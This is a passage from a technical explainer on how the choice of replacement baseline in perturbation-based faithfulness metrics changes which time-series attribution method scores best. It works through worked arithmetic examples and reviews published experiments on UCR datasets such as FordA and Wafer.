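$$x_i = 0.9\,x_{i-1} + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ 0.19).$$

Höllig and colleagues use the same coefficient of 0.9 for one of their synthetic processes. With a noise variance of 0.19, every value has mean 0 and variance $0.9^2 + 0.19 = 1$, and neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.9. The difference between neighbours therefore has a variance of $2(1 - 0.9) = 0.2$, so the typical jump from one step to the next is $\sqrt{0.2}$, or 0.45.

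Now overwrite one step with a value $b$ that is independent of the rest of the series. The difference between $b$ and a neighbour has a mean square of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(b - x_{i-1})^2\big] = 1 + \operatorname{Var}(b) + \mathbb{E}[b]^2.$$

Replacing a value with the process mean, 0, adds no variance to the process's own variance of 1, so the typical jump is 1.0. Independent draws with the same variance as the process give a typical jump of $\sqrt{1 + 1} = 1.41$. Uniform draws on $[-3, 3]$ have a variance of $6^2/12 = 3$ and give $\sqrt{1 + 3} = 2.0$.

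The table gives the typical jump between a replaced value and a kept one, and between two neighbouring replaced values. The second jump also matters if the evaluator overwrites a whole block.

| Replacement | Replaced next to kept | Replaced next to replaced |
|---|---|---|
| None (original series) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Mean of the process | 1.00 | 0 |
| Independent Gaussian draws, variance 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
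| Uniform draws on $[-3, 3]$ | 2.00 | 2.45 |
| Uniform draws on $[0, 1]$ | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Fresh series from the generator | 1.41 | 0.45 |
| Generator, conditional on the kept values | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The two uniform rows show how much the unstated range matters. Draws on $[0, 1]$ have nearly the same roughness as the original inside the block, but they sit at the wrong level and create a jump at each end. Draws on $[-3, 3]$ turn the whole block into noise more than five times as rough as the original.

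Whether a jump affects the output depends on the model. Suppose a network contains a filter that responds whenever two neighbouring values differ by more than 1. It responds at about 2.5% of the steps in the original series. Next to a single replaced value, it responds 32% of the time with the mean, 48% with independent Gaussian draws and 67% with uniform draws on $[-3, 3]$. If the network uses this filter to detect faults, each of these baselines adds false evidence of a fault, and uniform draws add the most.

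A network that detects flat stretches would react the opposite way. A block of 50 steps at the mean contains 49 consecutive jumps of exactly zero, which the autoregressive process never produces. For that network, the mean would be the most disruptive baseline in the table. So the size of the jump alone does not determine which baseline is best.

### Why a fresh series from the generator doesn't fit

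The known generator produces values with the correct mean, variance and texture, but the jump between a generated value and a neighboring kept one is still 1.41, the same as with independent Gaussian draws. This is because the fresh series $\tilde{x}$ comes from a separate run of the process, so its values are independent of the original series. Where the original is at 1.8, for example, the fresh series may well be at −0.7.

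To keep the series continuous, the evaluator would have to draw from the generator conditionally on the kept values. For a single removed step between neighbours $a$ and $b$, the autoregressive process gives

$$x_i \mid a, b \ \sim\ \mathcal{N}\!\left(\frac{0.9}{1 + 0.9^2}(a + b),\ \frac{0.19}{1 + 0.9^2}\right).$$

With neighbours at 1.8 and 1.6, the conditional draw has a mean of 1.69 and a standard deviation of 0.32. The mean of the process, 0, is more than five standard deviations below that, so it is almost impossible at this position even though it is the most common level in the series as a whole. An unconditional draw lands within two of those standard deviations of 1.69 (between 1.04 and 2.34) only about 14% of the time.

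Averaging the two neighbours gives 1.70, almost the same as the conditional mean. But averaging leaves out the noise, so the repaired stretch is smoother than the original, with a typical jump of 0.31 instead of 0.45. A conditional draw restores the correct jump, but it also restores much of the removed value, since the two neighbours account for about 90% of its variance. The same trade-off applies to models that learn to fill gaps in real series.

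How badly an unconditional draw fits depends on which steps the evaluator replaces. Replacing 50 isolated steps of a long series creates 100 unusual jumps, one on each side of every replaced step, while replacing one block of 50 with values from a single fresh series creates only two, at the ends of the block. Conditioning hardly changes the draw in the middle of the block, because the nearest kept values are about 25 steps away and the correlation at that distance is only $0.9^{25} \approx 0.07$. Conditional draws therefore matter more for metrics that remove the highest-scoring steps one by one than for metrics that remove long blocks.

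How well a fresh draw fits the kept values also depends on the process that generated the series. In independent noise, no value depends on the others, so a fresh draw is already a correct conditional draw. The same is true of a fixed sine wave plus independent noise if the wave has the same phase in every series. If each series starts at a random phase, the fresh wave will usually be out of phase with the kept one.

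### What papers wrote in during 2026

Recent papers often replace removed values with constants, even when they argue for more realistic changes. *NVExplain* warns that naive changes to a series can violate its continuity and seasonality, so it fits its local explanations by reshuffling blocks of the series and varying the strength of its frequencies, which keeps much of the structure intact. But its faithfulness test uses the channel mean over the dataset. If a series has a trend, this mean can be far from any recent value. For example, if an exchange rate spent years near 0.70 and now stands near 1.00, replacing a recent value with a dataset mean of 0.75 would look like a sudden crash.

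*NVExplain* does include a safeguard. A forecast passes only if replacing the top-ranked values changes it more, by a set margin, than replacing random or bottom-ranked values. Like the degradation score, this check corrects only for disruption that is the same whichever values are replaced. For its second metric, AOPC, *NVExplain* describes values as progressively "removed" but doesn't restate what replaces them.

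*Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), on removing artifacts from recordings of brain activity, uses zeros and makes a similar correction. It subtracts the effect of zeroing random samples from the effect of zeroing the top-ranked ones, at five fractions of the signal. Negative differences count as 0, so an attribution that does worse than chance gets the same score as one that matches it.

*AnchorMoE* (2026) replaces removed values with training-set means on synthetic data, where XTSC-Bench would draw replacements from the data generator. The synthetic series are Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.18, with 16-step patterns planted in it. If the noise is independent from step to step, fresh draws would match the background distribution exactly and take almost no compute. Means replace noisy stretches with much smoother ones. The term "train-set means" also doesn't specify whether each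 time step has its own mean or each channel has a single one.

Baseline names can mean different things in different papers. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) compares zero, "uniform" and mean replacement, but its classifier works on patches of the series, each with weights over $M$ learned concepts. "Uniform" here means giving every concept the constant weight $1/M$, with no random draw. The mean is the average weights at that position in the training data. The weights of a patch normally sum to 1. Uniform and mean replacement preserve this sum, while zero replacement produces a patch that belongs to no concept.

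Video research offers further options, because a video is also a sequence in time. *READ* (2026) replaces removed regions with the mean of the clip, the counterpart of a series mean. Because its models can process shorter sequences, it also runs a version in which only the retained parts enter the model. *What Places an Action Boundary?* (2026) fills removed steps with features from the same time points in other videos that do not contain the action in question, and averages the results over three such donors. This method could also be used on real sensor data that has class labels but no generator. Donor values are realistic in themselves but, like those of a fresh series from a generator, are chosen without regard to the values on either side of the gap.

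*A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution* (2026), on recommendation systems, replaces removed values with a mask and runs the faithfulness test on a second model trained on masked inputs, so that masks are no longer unusual. For clinical data, *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) reports AOPC under three kinds of change, which it calls neighbourhood-based, removal and marginal. "Marginal" normally means drawing from a variable's overall distribution, regardless of the surrounding values. Reporting several replacements lets readers check whether a method's lead depends on one of them.

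Some papers do not state the replacement value. In Kechyn's description of the grocery experiment, every channel starts at "a reference value", and the account of the deletion and insertion tests refers only to masking positions and a "baselined input". It is unclear how often papers omit the value, but here the omission affects what the result means. Deletion in attribution order changed the forecasts significantly more than deletion in random order, with a mean gap of 0.22 over 30 series. The test measured how the forecaster responds to days without sales if the reference value was zero, or to days with average sales if it was a channel mean.

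## Why can changing the baseline change which attribution method wins?

Many attribution methods have a built-in reference value, and the method whose reference value matches a faithfulness metric's baseline tends to score best on that metric. This can be shown exactly for a linear model, because the effect of every replacement is easy to calculate. In non-linear models, the spread of the replacement values matters as well as their mean.

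### Only the mean shifts the score of a linear model

Let $f(x) = \sum_k w_k x_k$, and suppose an evaluator overwrites step $i$ with a random draw $B$ that has mean $m$ and variance $v$. The output drops by $w_i(x_i - B)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{drop}_i] = w_i(x_i - m) = w_i x_i - m\,w_i, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\text{drop}_i) = w_i^2\,v.$$

A constant baseline is the special case $v = 0$. The mean of the draws determines the expected drop. Their spread only adds noise, which the evaluator can reduce by averaging over more draws.

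The right-hand side of the first formula is one attribution, gradient times input, minus $m$ times another, the plain gradient. With a baseline of zero, only gradient times input remains, which is why it matched the drops exactly in the four-step example. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, 2017) describes gradient times input as having an implicit zero baseline.

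The meaning of that implicit zero depends on how the data are scaled. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Lorenz-63 system, a simple three-equation model of chaotic, weather-like behaviour. In raw coordinates, zero is a state the system never visits, but after normalisation it is the mean state, so the same formula compares the input with a different reference in each case.

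Integrated gradients lets the user choose the starting input $x'$. In a linear model the slope is constant along the path, so the score of step $i$ is $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$. This equals the expected drop when $x'$ is the mean of the metric's baseline.

### The four-step series under other baselines

The series $(6, 1, 0, 1)$ with weights $(1, 7, 4, 1)$ has a mean of 2, and uniform draws on its range, $[0, 6]$, have a mean of 3. The table gives the expected drops and their correlation with gradient times input, $(6, 7, 0, 1)$; the plain gradient, $(1, 7, 4, 1)$; and integrated gradients from a constant series of 2s, $(4, -7, -8, -1)$. The last row uses a constant of −3.

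| Baseline | Expected drops | Gradient times input | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (6, 7, 0, 1) | **1.00** | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Series mean, 2 | (4, −7, −8, −1) | 0.27 | −0.81 | **1.00** |
| Uniform on [0, 6] | (3, −14, −12, −2) | 0.06 | −0.91 | **0.98** |
| Constant −3 | (9, 28, 12, 4) | 0.63 | **0.95** | −0.58 |

Each of the three attributions wins with at least one baseline, although the model, the series and the attributions stay the same. With a zero baseline, the steps rank 2, 1, 4, 3 from most to least important. With the series mean they rank 1, 4, 2, 3, and with uniform draws they rank 1, 4, 3, 2.

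A negative drop means that the output rises. Step 2 has the value 1 and a weight of 7, so replacing it with 2 raises the output from 14 to 21. Replacing the whole series with 2s gives an output of 26, and replacing it with uniform draws gives 39 on average. For this model, a baseline series that is meant to carry no information is stronger evidence for the class than the original series.

The same reversal occurs with deletion curves, where a smaller area under the curve is better. Replacing deleted values with zeros gives an area of 3.75 for gradient times input and 5.50 for integrated gradients with a baseline of 2. Replacing them with the series mean gives areas of 19.00 and 14.75, so integrated gradients wins.

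The plain gradient wins in the last row because a strongly negative $m$ adds a large multiple of the gradient to the expected drops. In this example, the plain gradient beats gradient times input for every baseline below about −1.22. The value −3 is outside the range of the four-step series, but it is a typical minimum for a z-normalised series. An evaluator who uses the "black" baseline on z-normalised data may therefore favour the plain gradient unintentionally.

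Ignoring the signs changes the result again. If the evaluator compares only the sizes of the scores with the sizes of the average drops under uniform draws, the plain gradient comes first (0.95), ahead of integrated gradients from a baseline of 2 (0.91) and gradient times input (0.15).

The table uses averages over infinitely many uniform draws. A single draw on $[0, 6]$ has a variance of 3, which gives the drop at step 2 a standard deviation of about 12 around its mean of −14. Steps 2 and 3 come out in the wrong order 45% of the time with one independent draw per step, and about 8% of the time with 100 draws per step. An evaluator who draws only once could mistake this noise for a difference between methods.

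On z-normalised data, most of these disagreements would disappear if the model were linear. Zero, the series mean, matched Gaussian draws and uniform draws on $[-3, 3]$ all have a mean of 0, so they would give the same expected drops. Uniform draws between the minimum and maximum of a lopsided series would give different drops, because their mean is not 0. For a series that runs from −2 to 5, it is 1.5. If zeros and symmetric uniform draws rank methods differently on z-normalised data, either there were too few draws or the model is non-linear.

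### What non-linearity adds

The simplest non-linear case is $f(x) = x^2$ with a single step. Replacing $x$ with the mean, 0, lowers the output by $x^2$. Replacing it with draws of mean 0 and variance 1 lowers it by $x^2 - 1$ on average, because the squared draws average 1. At $x = 0.5$, the first baseline gives a drop of 0.25 and the second gives a rise of 0.75. For any smooth function of one step, the average output after replacement is approximately

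$$\mathbb{E}[f(B)] \approx f(m) + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(m)\,v,$$

so the spread of the draws matters wherever the function curves.

This can also change the order of the steps. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 + 4x_2^2$ at the input $(1, 0.8)$. Replacing each step separately with 0 gives drops of 1 and 2.56, so step 2 is more important. Replacing each step with random draws of mean 0 and variance 1 gives average drops of 0 and −1.44, so step 1 is more important. Integrated gradients from zero gives scores of 1 and 2.56, while GradientSHAP gives 0 and −1.44 if its starting inputs also have mean 0 and variance 1. Each method's scores therefore have a correlation of 1 with the drops under its own baseline and −1 with the drops under the other, even though both baselines have the same mean.

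In a longer series, the same arithmetic can make a flat stretch look like evidence for another class. Suppose a classifier distinguishes a running engine from a stopped one by summing the squared values of the recording, and an evaluator replaces a block of 50 steps whose values have mean 0 and variance 1. Replacing the block with the series mean lowers the sum by about 50 and pushes the classifier towards "stopped". Random draws with mean 0 and variance 1 leave the sum unchanged on average, and uniform draws on $[-3, 3]$, which have variance 3, add about 100. Depending on the baseline, the block appears to support "running", to be irrelevant or to count against "running".

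In image recognition, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, describe two ways that replacement values can introduce another class. A patch from a different photograph contains its own objects, which the model may recognise. An artificial patch can resemble a class by accident, as when a regular pattern of blanked-out squares leads a model to predict "checkerboard". Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, found that for most of the baselines they tried, image models confidently predicted a class even when the whole image consisted of replacement values. In time series, a stretch from another recording could contain patterns that the model recognises, and a constant stretch could resemble a class by accident.

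### Two propositions about the best method

Picard and colleagues also analyze the dependence on the baseline mathematically. They consider a linear model with $d$ features and define the deletion score as the sum of the model's outputs after replacing 1, 2, …, $d$ features with the baseline, where lower is better. Their first proposition is that, with a baseline of zero, four methods achieve the lowest possible deletion score: gradient times input, integrated gradients, feature occlusion and the method from *RISE*, which averages the model's output over many randomly masked copies of the input.

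The proof rests on how often each replacement counts. The feature that the evaluator overwrites first stays overwritten in all $d$ altered inputs, the next one in $d - 1$ of them, and so on. If $u_j$ is the $j$-th feature in the order and $\delta_{u_j}$ is the drop that it causes, then

$$\text{Deletion} = d\,f(x) - \sum_{j=1}^{d} (d - j + 1)\,\delta_{u_j}.$$

The score is lowest when the largest drops come first. Replacing feature $i$ with zero lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, and all four methods rank the features by this amount. Occlusion with zeros and integrated gradients from zero both give exactly $w_i x_i$, while *RISE* gives half of $w_i x_i$ plus a constant. Picard and colleagues include an extra factor of ½ for integrated gradients, which is wrong because the attributions would then add up to only half the change in output, but it doesn't affect the order.

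The second proposition concerns noise, where the evaluator adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the old value $x_i$. Picard and colleagues conclude that saliency and SmoothGrad, which both equal the weights $w_i$ in a linear model, achieve the lowest deletion score.

That conclusion has the wrong sign. The added number averages ½, so it changes the output by $+w_i/2$ on average, and the "drop" is $-w_i/2$. Overwriting the features with the smallest weights first gives the lowest deletion score, but saliency puts the largest first. In the four-step example, the outputs sum to 77.5 for the saliency order, the worst possible result, 74.5 for gradient times input, and 67 for the reverse of the saliency order. If the noise lay between −1 and 0, saliency would be the best method, with a sum of 34.5, compared with 37.5 for gradient times input and 45 for the reverse order. With noise that is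 symmetric around zero, the expected output never changes and all orders tie.

The error does not affect the broader argument. No single ranking is best for both baselines, because the best order depends on $w_i x_i$ when features are replaced with zeros, but only on the weights, ascending or descending, when noise is added.

The second proposition is nevertheless no evidence about the uniform baseline, which replaces the old value. The effect of added noise doesn't depend on $x_i$, whereas replacement by draws between 0 and 1 gives an expected drop of $w_i(x_i - \tfrac{1}{2})$. The two operations give very different results on the four-step series:

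| Operation, with draws on [0, 1] | Expected drops | Gradient times input | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the draw to the old value | (−0.5, −3.5, −2, −0.5) | −0.35 | −1.00 |
| Replacing the old value with the draw | (5.5, 3.5, −2, 0.5) | 0.91 | −0.07 |

Anyone who cites the proposition to explain results with uniform replacement is applying it to a different test.

### When a method and its metric share a baseline

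Feature occlusion and the faithfulness estimate both replace each time step in turn and record the drop in output. If both use the same replacement value $b$, the metric correlates a list of numbers with itself. The correlation is therefore 1.00 for any model and any value of $b$, unless all the drops are equal, which makes it undefined.

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) makes this objection to AOPC in text classification. If an evaluator deletes only one word, the metric is identical to leave-one-out, a basic attribution method. The test then measures how similar another method is to leave-one-out, so a high score shows faithfulness only if leave-one-out is itself faithful. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) extends the objection to perturbation metrics in general. It also reports that the creators of the M4 benchmark acknowledged a possible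 bias towards LIME, an attribution method that, like the metrics, alters inputs and records the outputs.

Metrics that only check the sum of the attribution scores have a similar problem. Sarpong and Commey point out that methods such as integrated gradients pass them trivially, because their scores always add up to the change in output.

A shared baseline can also hide a real error. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, imagine a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. For a patient whose recorded level is 0, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives blood sugar a score of 0 because the value equals the baseline, even though that value is why the model predicts danger.

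When an attribution method and the metric used to evaluate it share a zero baseline, the metric can fail to detect the method's mistakes. Suppose a sensor fails and records zeros for 20 steps, and a classifier predicts "fault" because of them. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives all 20 steps a score of 0. Overwriting those steps with zeros changes nothing, so the evaluator finds no drop in the classifier's output and the scores appear correct. Ancona and colleagues identify the underlying ambiguity, which is that a real measurement can equal the placeholder for a missing one. Replacing the 20 zeros with ordinary readings would show that the classifier relied on them.

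Blücher and colleagues measured how much a method gains from a matching baseline. They explained an image classifier with Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a feature over many subsets of the other features. They replaced the omitted parts of the image using four rules: the average colour of the dataset, a patch from a random training image, a colour from the same image, and a fill based on the surrounding pixels. They then used the same four rules in the metric, with two ways of scoring. Attributions computed with the same rule as the metric came first in six of the eight comparisons and were at most 0.0015 behind in the other two.

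When the metric filled in removed pixels from the surrounding ones, Shapley values scored 0.47 if they used the same rule and 0.40 if they used the average colour, on a scale where random attributions score 0. The best other type of method scored 0.35. Blücher and colleagues find this reassuring because Shapley values stayed ahead even with a mismatched baseline. But matching the baseline raised the Shapley score by 0.07, more than the 0.05 lead it had without matching, so a matching baseline could easily change which of two methods of similar quality scores higher.

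Sturmfels and colleagues found a hint of the same effect for integrated gradients on 1,000 images. A blurred starting input did especially well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them. They asked whether a uniform random starting input would do better if the test used uniform noise, but left that for future work.

Researchers can also train an attribution method to optimise the metric directly. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trained a neural network to produce image attributions that maximise the area under the insertion curve. On average, it scored higher on insertion and deletion than the competing methods, which was the aim of the training. They say the approach is sound if the user wants faithfulness in the sense of these curves. Checks outside the training objective give better evidence for the method. In one such check, the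 attributions changed, as they should, when the model's parameters were randomised.

### Does the baseline define the question?

One argument for using the same baseline in the method and the metric is that a score has meaning only relative to a point of comparison, and the baseline sets that point according to what the user wants to know. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) make a similar argument in *Carefully choose the baseline*. They trained a network to predict the global mean temperature from annual temperature maps and found that changing the baseline changed both the size and the spatial pattern of the attributions. They consider this useful because different baselines can address different scientific questions, provided that researchers state which one they used.

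Experimental support comes from Higgs and colleagues, who trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system and compared seven attribution methods. The methods fell into three groups: the plain gradient, methods with an implicit reference such as gradient times input, and methods with a chosen reference such as integrated gradients. The signed scores of the first two groups were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.02. A test built for gradient times input would therefore make the plain gradient look like a failure, even if it measured the slope perfectly.

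Higgs and colleagues judged each group against its own standard, which they computed by applying the matching formula to the system's known equations instead of the network. This avoids circularity because the standard doesn't depend on the model under test, but it means the comparison tests the network's physical realism along with the attribution. Their network sometimes departed most from the physics where its forecasts were best, and an attribution that faithfully described such a departure would get a low score.

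The defence partly works for the four-step example. Gradient times input correctly gives the effect of replacing each step with 0, and integrated gradients with a baseline of 2 correctly gives the effect of replacing it with the series mean. Neither is more faithful in general, and an evaluator who declares a winner has only chosen one of the two comparisons. The evaluator should state that comparison in the result, for example "best predicts the effect of replacing a step with the series mean".

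However, Shanklin and colleagues argue that the intended use has to justify the points of comparison. They examine the notices in which US lenders must state their main reasons for refusing credit. The legal setting supports some of the evaluation choices in one bank's proposed procedure for selecting these reasons, but the procedure's mathematical properties do not settle the others. By the same standard, an engineer who wants to know why a recording counts as faulty probably wants a comparison with a healthy engine, which a flat line at zero doesn't provide. Integrated gradients often starts from zero, but that doesn't justify using zero in the metric.

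Mamalakis and colleagues think the issue is less serious in classification, where a single uninformative baseline should be enough because the classes already define the comparison. This holds only if an uninformative baseline exists. For the classifier that adds up squared values, a flat stretch is evidence for "stopped", so the list of classes alone does not tell the evaluator which replacement values to use.

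When a method computes exactly the same drops as the metric, the metric cannot test it, even if the baseline is well justified. The test is informative when the method only approximates the drops or combines them differently. In the earlier example of $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, integrated gradients from zero gives each feature ½, but overwriting either feature with 0 lowers the output by 1. The two effect sizes differ despite the shared baseline because each feature matters only in the presence of the other. Infidelity, in the version that adds up the scores of overwritten steps, would give an error of ¼ for each single-step replacement.

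## How much do scores on real series change with the baseline?

On real data, changing the baseline can turn one of the highest faithfulness scores in an experiment into one of the lowest. Baer and colleagues measured this on FordA and three other datasets. In one case, with the same network, series and attributions, feature occlusion had a degradation score of 0.329 when they replaced time steps with a local mean and −0.164 when they used Gaussian draws.

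### Six replacement rules on four datasets

All four datasets come from the UCR archive and are z-normalised. FordB has the same engine-fault task as FordA, but its test recordings are noisier. Wafer contains sensor readings from chip manufacturing, with 152 steps per series and two classes. ElectricDevices contains 96-step records of household electricity use from seven types of appliance. ResNet and InceptionTime both classified more than 99% of the Wafer test series correctly. On FordB, ResNet's accuracy was 80% and InceptionTime's was 85%, and on ElectricDevices both were about 70% accurate.

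Baer and colleagues drew 300 test series per class and computed attributions for the predicted class with five methods: the gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, GradientSHAP and feature occlusion. To compute the degradation score, they overwrote each series 2% at a time until half of it was replaced.

They compared six replacement rules: zero, uniform draws from the range of the series, matched Gaussian draws, inversion, a sign flip that turns $x_i$ into $-x_i$, and a local mean. The local mean averages the most recent 10% of the series (50 steps on FordA), including the step the evaluator wants to remove.

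The table gives the average degradation scores of feature occlusion on ResNet.

| Replacement | FordA | FordB | Wafer | ElectricDevices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (series mean) | **0.130** | 0.058 | 0.138 | 0.271 |
| Local mean | 0.127 | **0.062** | **0.329** | **0.272** |
| Gaussian | 0.088 | 0.030 | −0.164 | −0.008 |
| Uniform | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.034 | 0.156 |
| Sign flip | 0.040 | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.220 |
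| Inversion | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.139 | 0.071 |

Feature occlusion scored higher with a zero baseline than with uniform draws on every dataset and with both networks. Its average score over the eight combinations of dataset and network was 0.18 with zero and 0.06 with uniform draws. The order of replacement therefore mattered little with uniform draws, perhaps because their roughness affected the networks wherever the draws were inserted.

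The local mean and zero give almost the same scores on FordA, probably because 50 measurements of engine noise average close to zero. On Wafer, which one scores higher depends on the network. Feature occlusion scored 0.329 with the local mean and 0.138 with zero on ResNet, but 0.058 and 0.278 on InceptionTime. Gaussian draws produced the highest score of all six rules on FordB with InceptionTime (0.182, against 0.103 for zero) but the lowest on Wafer with either network.

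The negative Wafer scores mean that noise did more damage at the steps feature occlusion ranked lowest than at those it ranked highest. This may be because Wafer recordings contain long, nearly flat stretches. Overwriting part of a flat stretch with a constant may change little, so feature occlusion gives those steps low scores. Gaussian noise there creates a disturbance that the network could classify as a defect.

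### Which method wins

The choice of baseline mattered at least as much on Wafer as the choice of attribution method. The scores of feature occlusion on ResNet span 0.49 across the six rules, whereas the scores of the five methods under the local mean span 0.32. The ranking changes as well:

| Method (Wafer, ResNet) | Local mean | Zero | Uniform | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature occlusion | **0.329** | **0.138** | 0.034 | −0.164 |
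| Integrated gradients | 0.198 | 0.064 | 0.012 | −0.105 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.172 | 0.050 | 0.019 | **0.084** |
| Gradient | 0.117 | −0.019 | −0.011 | −0.060 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.013 | 0.045 | **0.035** | 0.006 |

Feature occlusion ranks first when the baseline is the local mean and last when it is Gaussian draws. SmoothGrad ranks last with the local mean and first, by only 0.001, with uniform draws.

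Wafer is the most extreme of the four datasets. Over all datasets, networks and replacement rules, feature occlusion had the highest score in 37 of 48 comparisons. It scored highest in all eight comparisons with zero, five of the eight with uniform draws and four of the eight with Gaussian draws. In the other three comparisons with uniform draws, it trailed by only 0.001, which is too little to count as a real change in ranking. The margins were larger in the other four with Gaussian draws, all of which were on Wafer and ElectricDevices. Feature occlusion commonly uses zeros to compute its own scores. If it did so here, it had the advantage of sharing a baseline with the metric in the eight comparisons with zero.

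The ranking of methods changed less on FordA and FordB. Feature occlusion and integrated gradients stayed at or near the top, and the gradient scored at or below zero with every rule. The exception was GradientSHAP on FordA with ResNet, which scored 0.072 with a zero baseline, almost level with integrated gradients, but ranked last with Gaussian draws, at −0.040.

### Why the highest score does not identify the best baseline

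Zero or a local mean usually produces the highest scores in these results. High scores would justify using either as the baseline for real data only if the attributions were known to be correct, and nobody knows which of the 500 measurements ResNet relies on in a FordA recording. If a different baseline raises the score of a fixed attribution, the new baseline may be better at exposing the steps that the network uses, or it may just do more damage at the steps that the method happened to rank highly.

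A random ranking scores 0 on average with any baseline, because both orders of replacement are then random. The 0.130 on FordA therefore shows that feature occlusion identifies where zeros lower the network's confidence better than a random ranking does. It does not show whether losing the original values at those steps caused the drop.

Baer and colleagues found a reason to distrust the scores when they separated them by class. On FordB, with InceptionTime as the classifier and the local mean as the baseline, feature occlusion, integrated gradients and GradientSHAP scored clearly above zero for one class and clustered tightly around zero for the other. The gradient and SmoothGrad had mostly negative scores for the first class and scores near zero for the second. The test was therefore informative, whether favourable or unfavourable to the method, for only about half of the series.

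To expose such differences, they subtract a penalty from the average degradation score $\overline{\text{DS}}$. For two classes with averages $\overline{\text{DS}}_0$ and $\overline{\text{DS}}_1$, the class-adjusted degradation score is

$$\text{DS}_c(\alpha) = \overline{\text{DS}} - \alpha\,\Delta, \qquad \Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|\overline{\text{DS}}_1 - \overline{\text{DS}}_0\big|,$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the strength of the penalty. If one class scores 1 and the other 0, the average is 0.5, but with $\alpha = 1$ the adjusted score is 0.

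Baer and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ and equally large samples from each class. The formula then gives the lower of the two class scores, because the average is halfway between them and the formula subtracts half of the gap. The higher score is twice the average minus the lower one, so both can be calculated from the published figures. The table shows both scores for feature occlusion on ResNet.

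| Dataset and replacement | Average | Lower class (adjusted score) | Higher class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA, zero | 0.130 | 0.005 | 0.255 |
| FordA, local mean | 0.127 | 0.005 | 0.249 |
| FordA, Gaussian | 0.088 | 0.003 | 0.173 |
| FordA, uniform | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.022 |
| Wafer, local mean | 0.329 | 0.038 | 0.620 |
| Wafer, zero | 0.138 | 0.013 | 0.263 |
| Wafer, uniform | 0.034 | 0.001 | 0.067 |
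| Wafer, Gaussian | −0.164 | −0.367 | 0.039 |

Almost all of the zero baseline's advantage over uniform draws on FordA comes from one class. For the other class, the order of replacement made almost no difference with any baseline. The split between classes is even larger for InceptionTime. With zeros, its average score is 0.205 but its adjusted score is −0.001, so the more responsive class must have scored about 0.41.

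The score therefore depends on the mix of classes in the test sample. About 11% of the Wafer test series belong to the smaller class. Drawing series at random instead of taking 300 from each class would raise the local-mean score from 0.329 to about 0.56 if the larger class is the responsive one, or lower it to about 0.10 if the smaller class is.

Baer and colleagues also report that the replacement rules with the highest average scores often have the largest differences between classes. This is partly because, when one class stays near 0, the gap between the classes is about twice the average, so a higher average means a larger gap.

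Baer and colleagues attribute the gap to networks that associate a replacement value with one of the classes. Another possible explanation is that a network recognises a healthy engine only by finding no sign of a fault. In that case, no small group of steps supports the prediction, and even a perfect attribution would score about 0 with a perfect baseline. Both situations lower the class-adjusted score equally, so a low score is a reason to look at the classes separately but does not by itself show that the baseline is at fault.

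The adjusted score can also miss the problem when there are many classes. For more than two classes, $\Delta$ is half of the average absolute gap over all pairs. Suppose six of the seven classes in ElectricDevices scored 0.30 and the seventh scored 0. The average would be 0.257, and the adjusted score would be only slightly lower, at 0.214, because the unresponsive class appears in only 6 of the 21 pairs. In the experiment, adjustment lowered the score of feature occlusion with zeros on ElectricDevices only from 0.271 to 0.226, which is consistent with one class not responding at all.

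### Constants from −2 to 2

If a network associates zero with one class, another constant might be more neutral. Baer and colleagues tried constants from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. For feature occlusion on FordA with ResNet, the adjusted score was −0.086 at −1, 0.001 at −0.5, 0.005 at 0, 0.010 at 0.5 and 0.004 at 1. Although −1 and 1 are equally far from the mean of a z-normalised series, only −1 made replacing the least relevant steps more damaging than replacing the most relevant ones for one of the classes.

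A constant of 0.5 was often the best choice on FordA and FordB. On Wafer, the best constant depended on the attribution method. With ResNet, it was 0.5 for feature occlusion and 1.5 for the gradient. An evaluator who tuned the constant separately for each method would be comparing the methods under different tests.

Tuning also helped little on the engine data, FordA, where the adjusted score of feature occlusion was only 0.010 even at 0.5. No constant on the grid made both classes respond clearly to the order of replacement. Baer and colleagues suggest testing each series with several replacements that push the prediction towards different classes. They also caution that four datasets and two networks are a narrow basis for general claims. In later work they used synthetic series.

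### Earlier tests: flipped predictions and infidelity

A similar class effect is probably present in an experiment by Schlegel and Keim (2023). *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI* compared 16 replacement rules and seven attribution methods on FordA, FordB and ElectricDevices. Nine rules replaced single time steps and seven replaced blocks of 10% of the series. The replacement values included zero, local and dataset means, the dataset's minimum and maximum, random values between a minimum and a maximum, and values outside the normal range.

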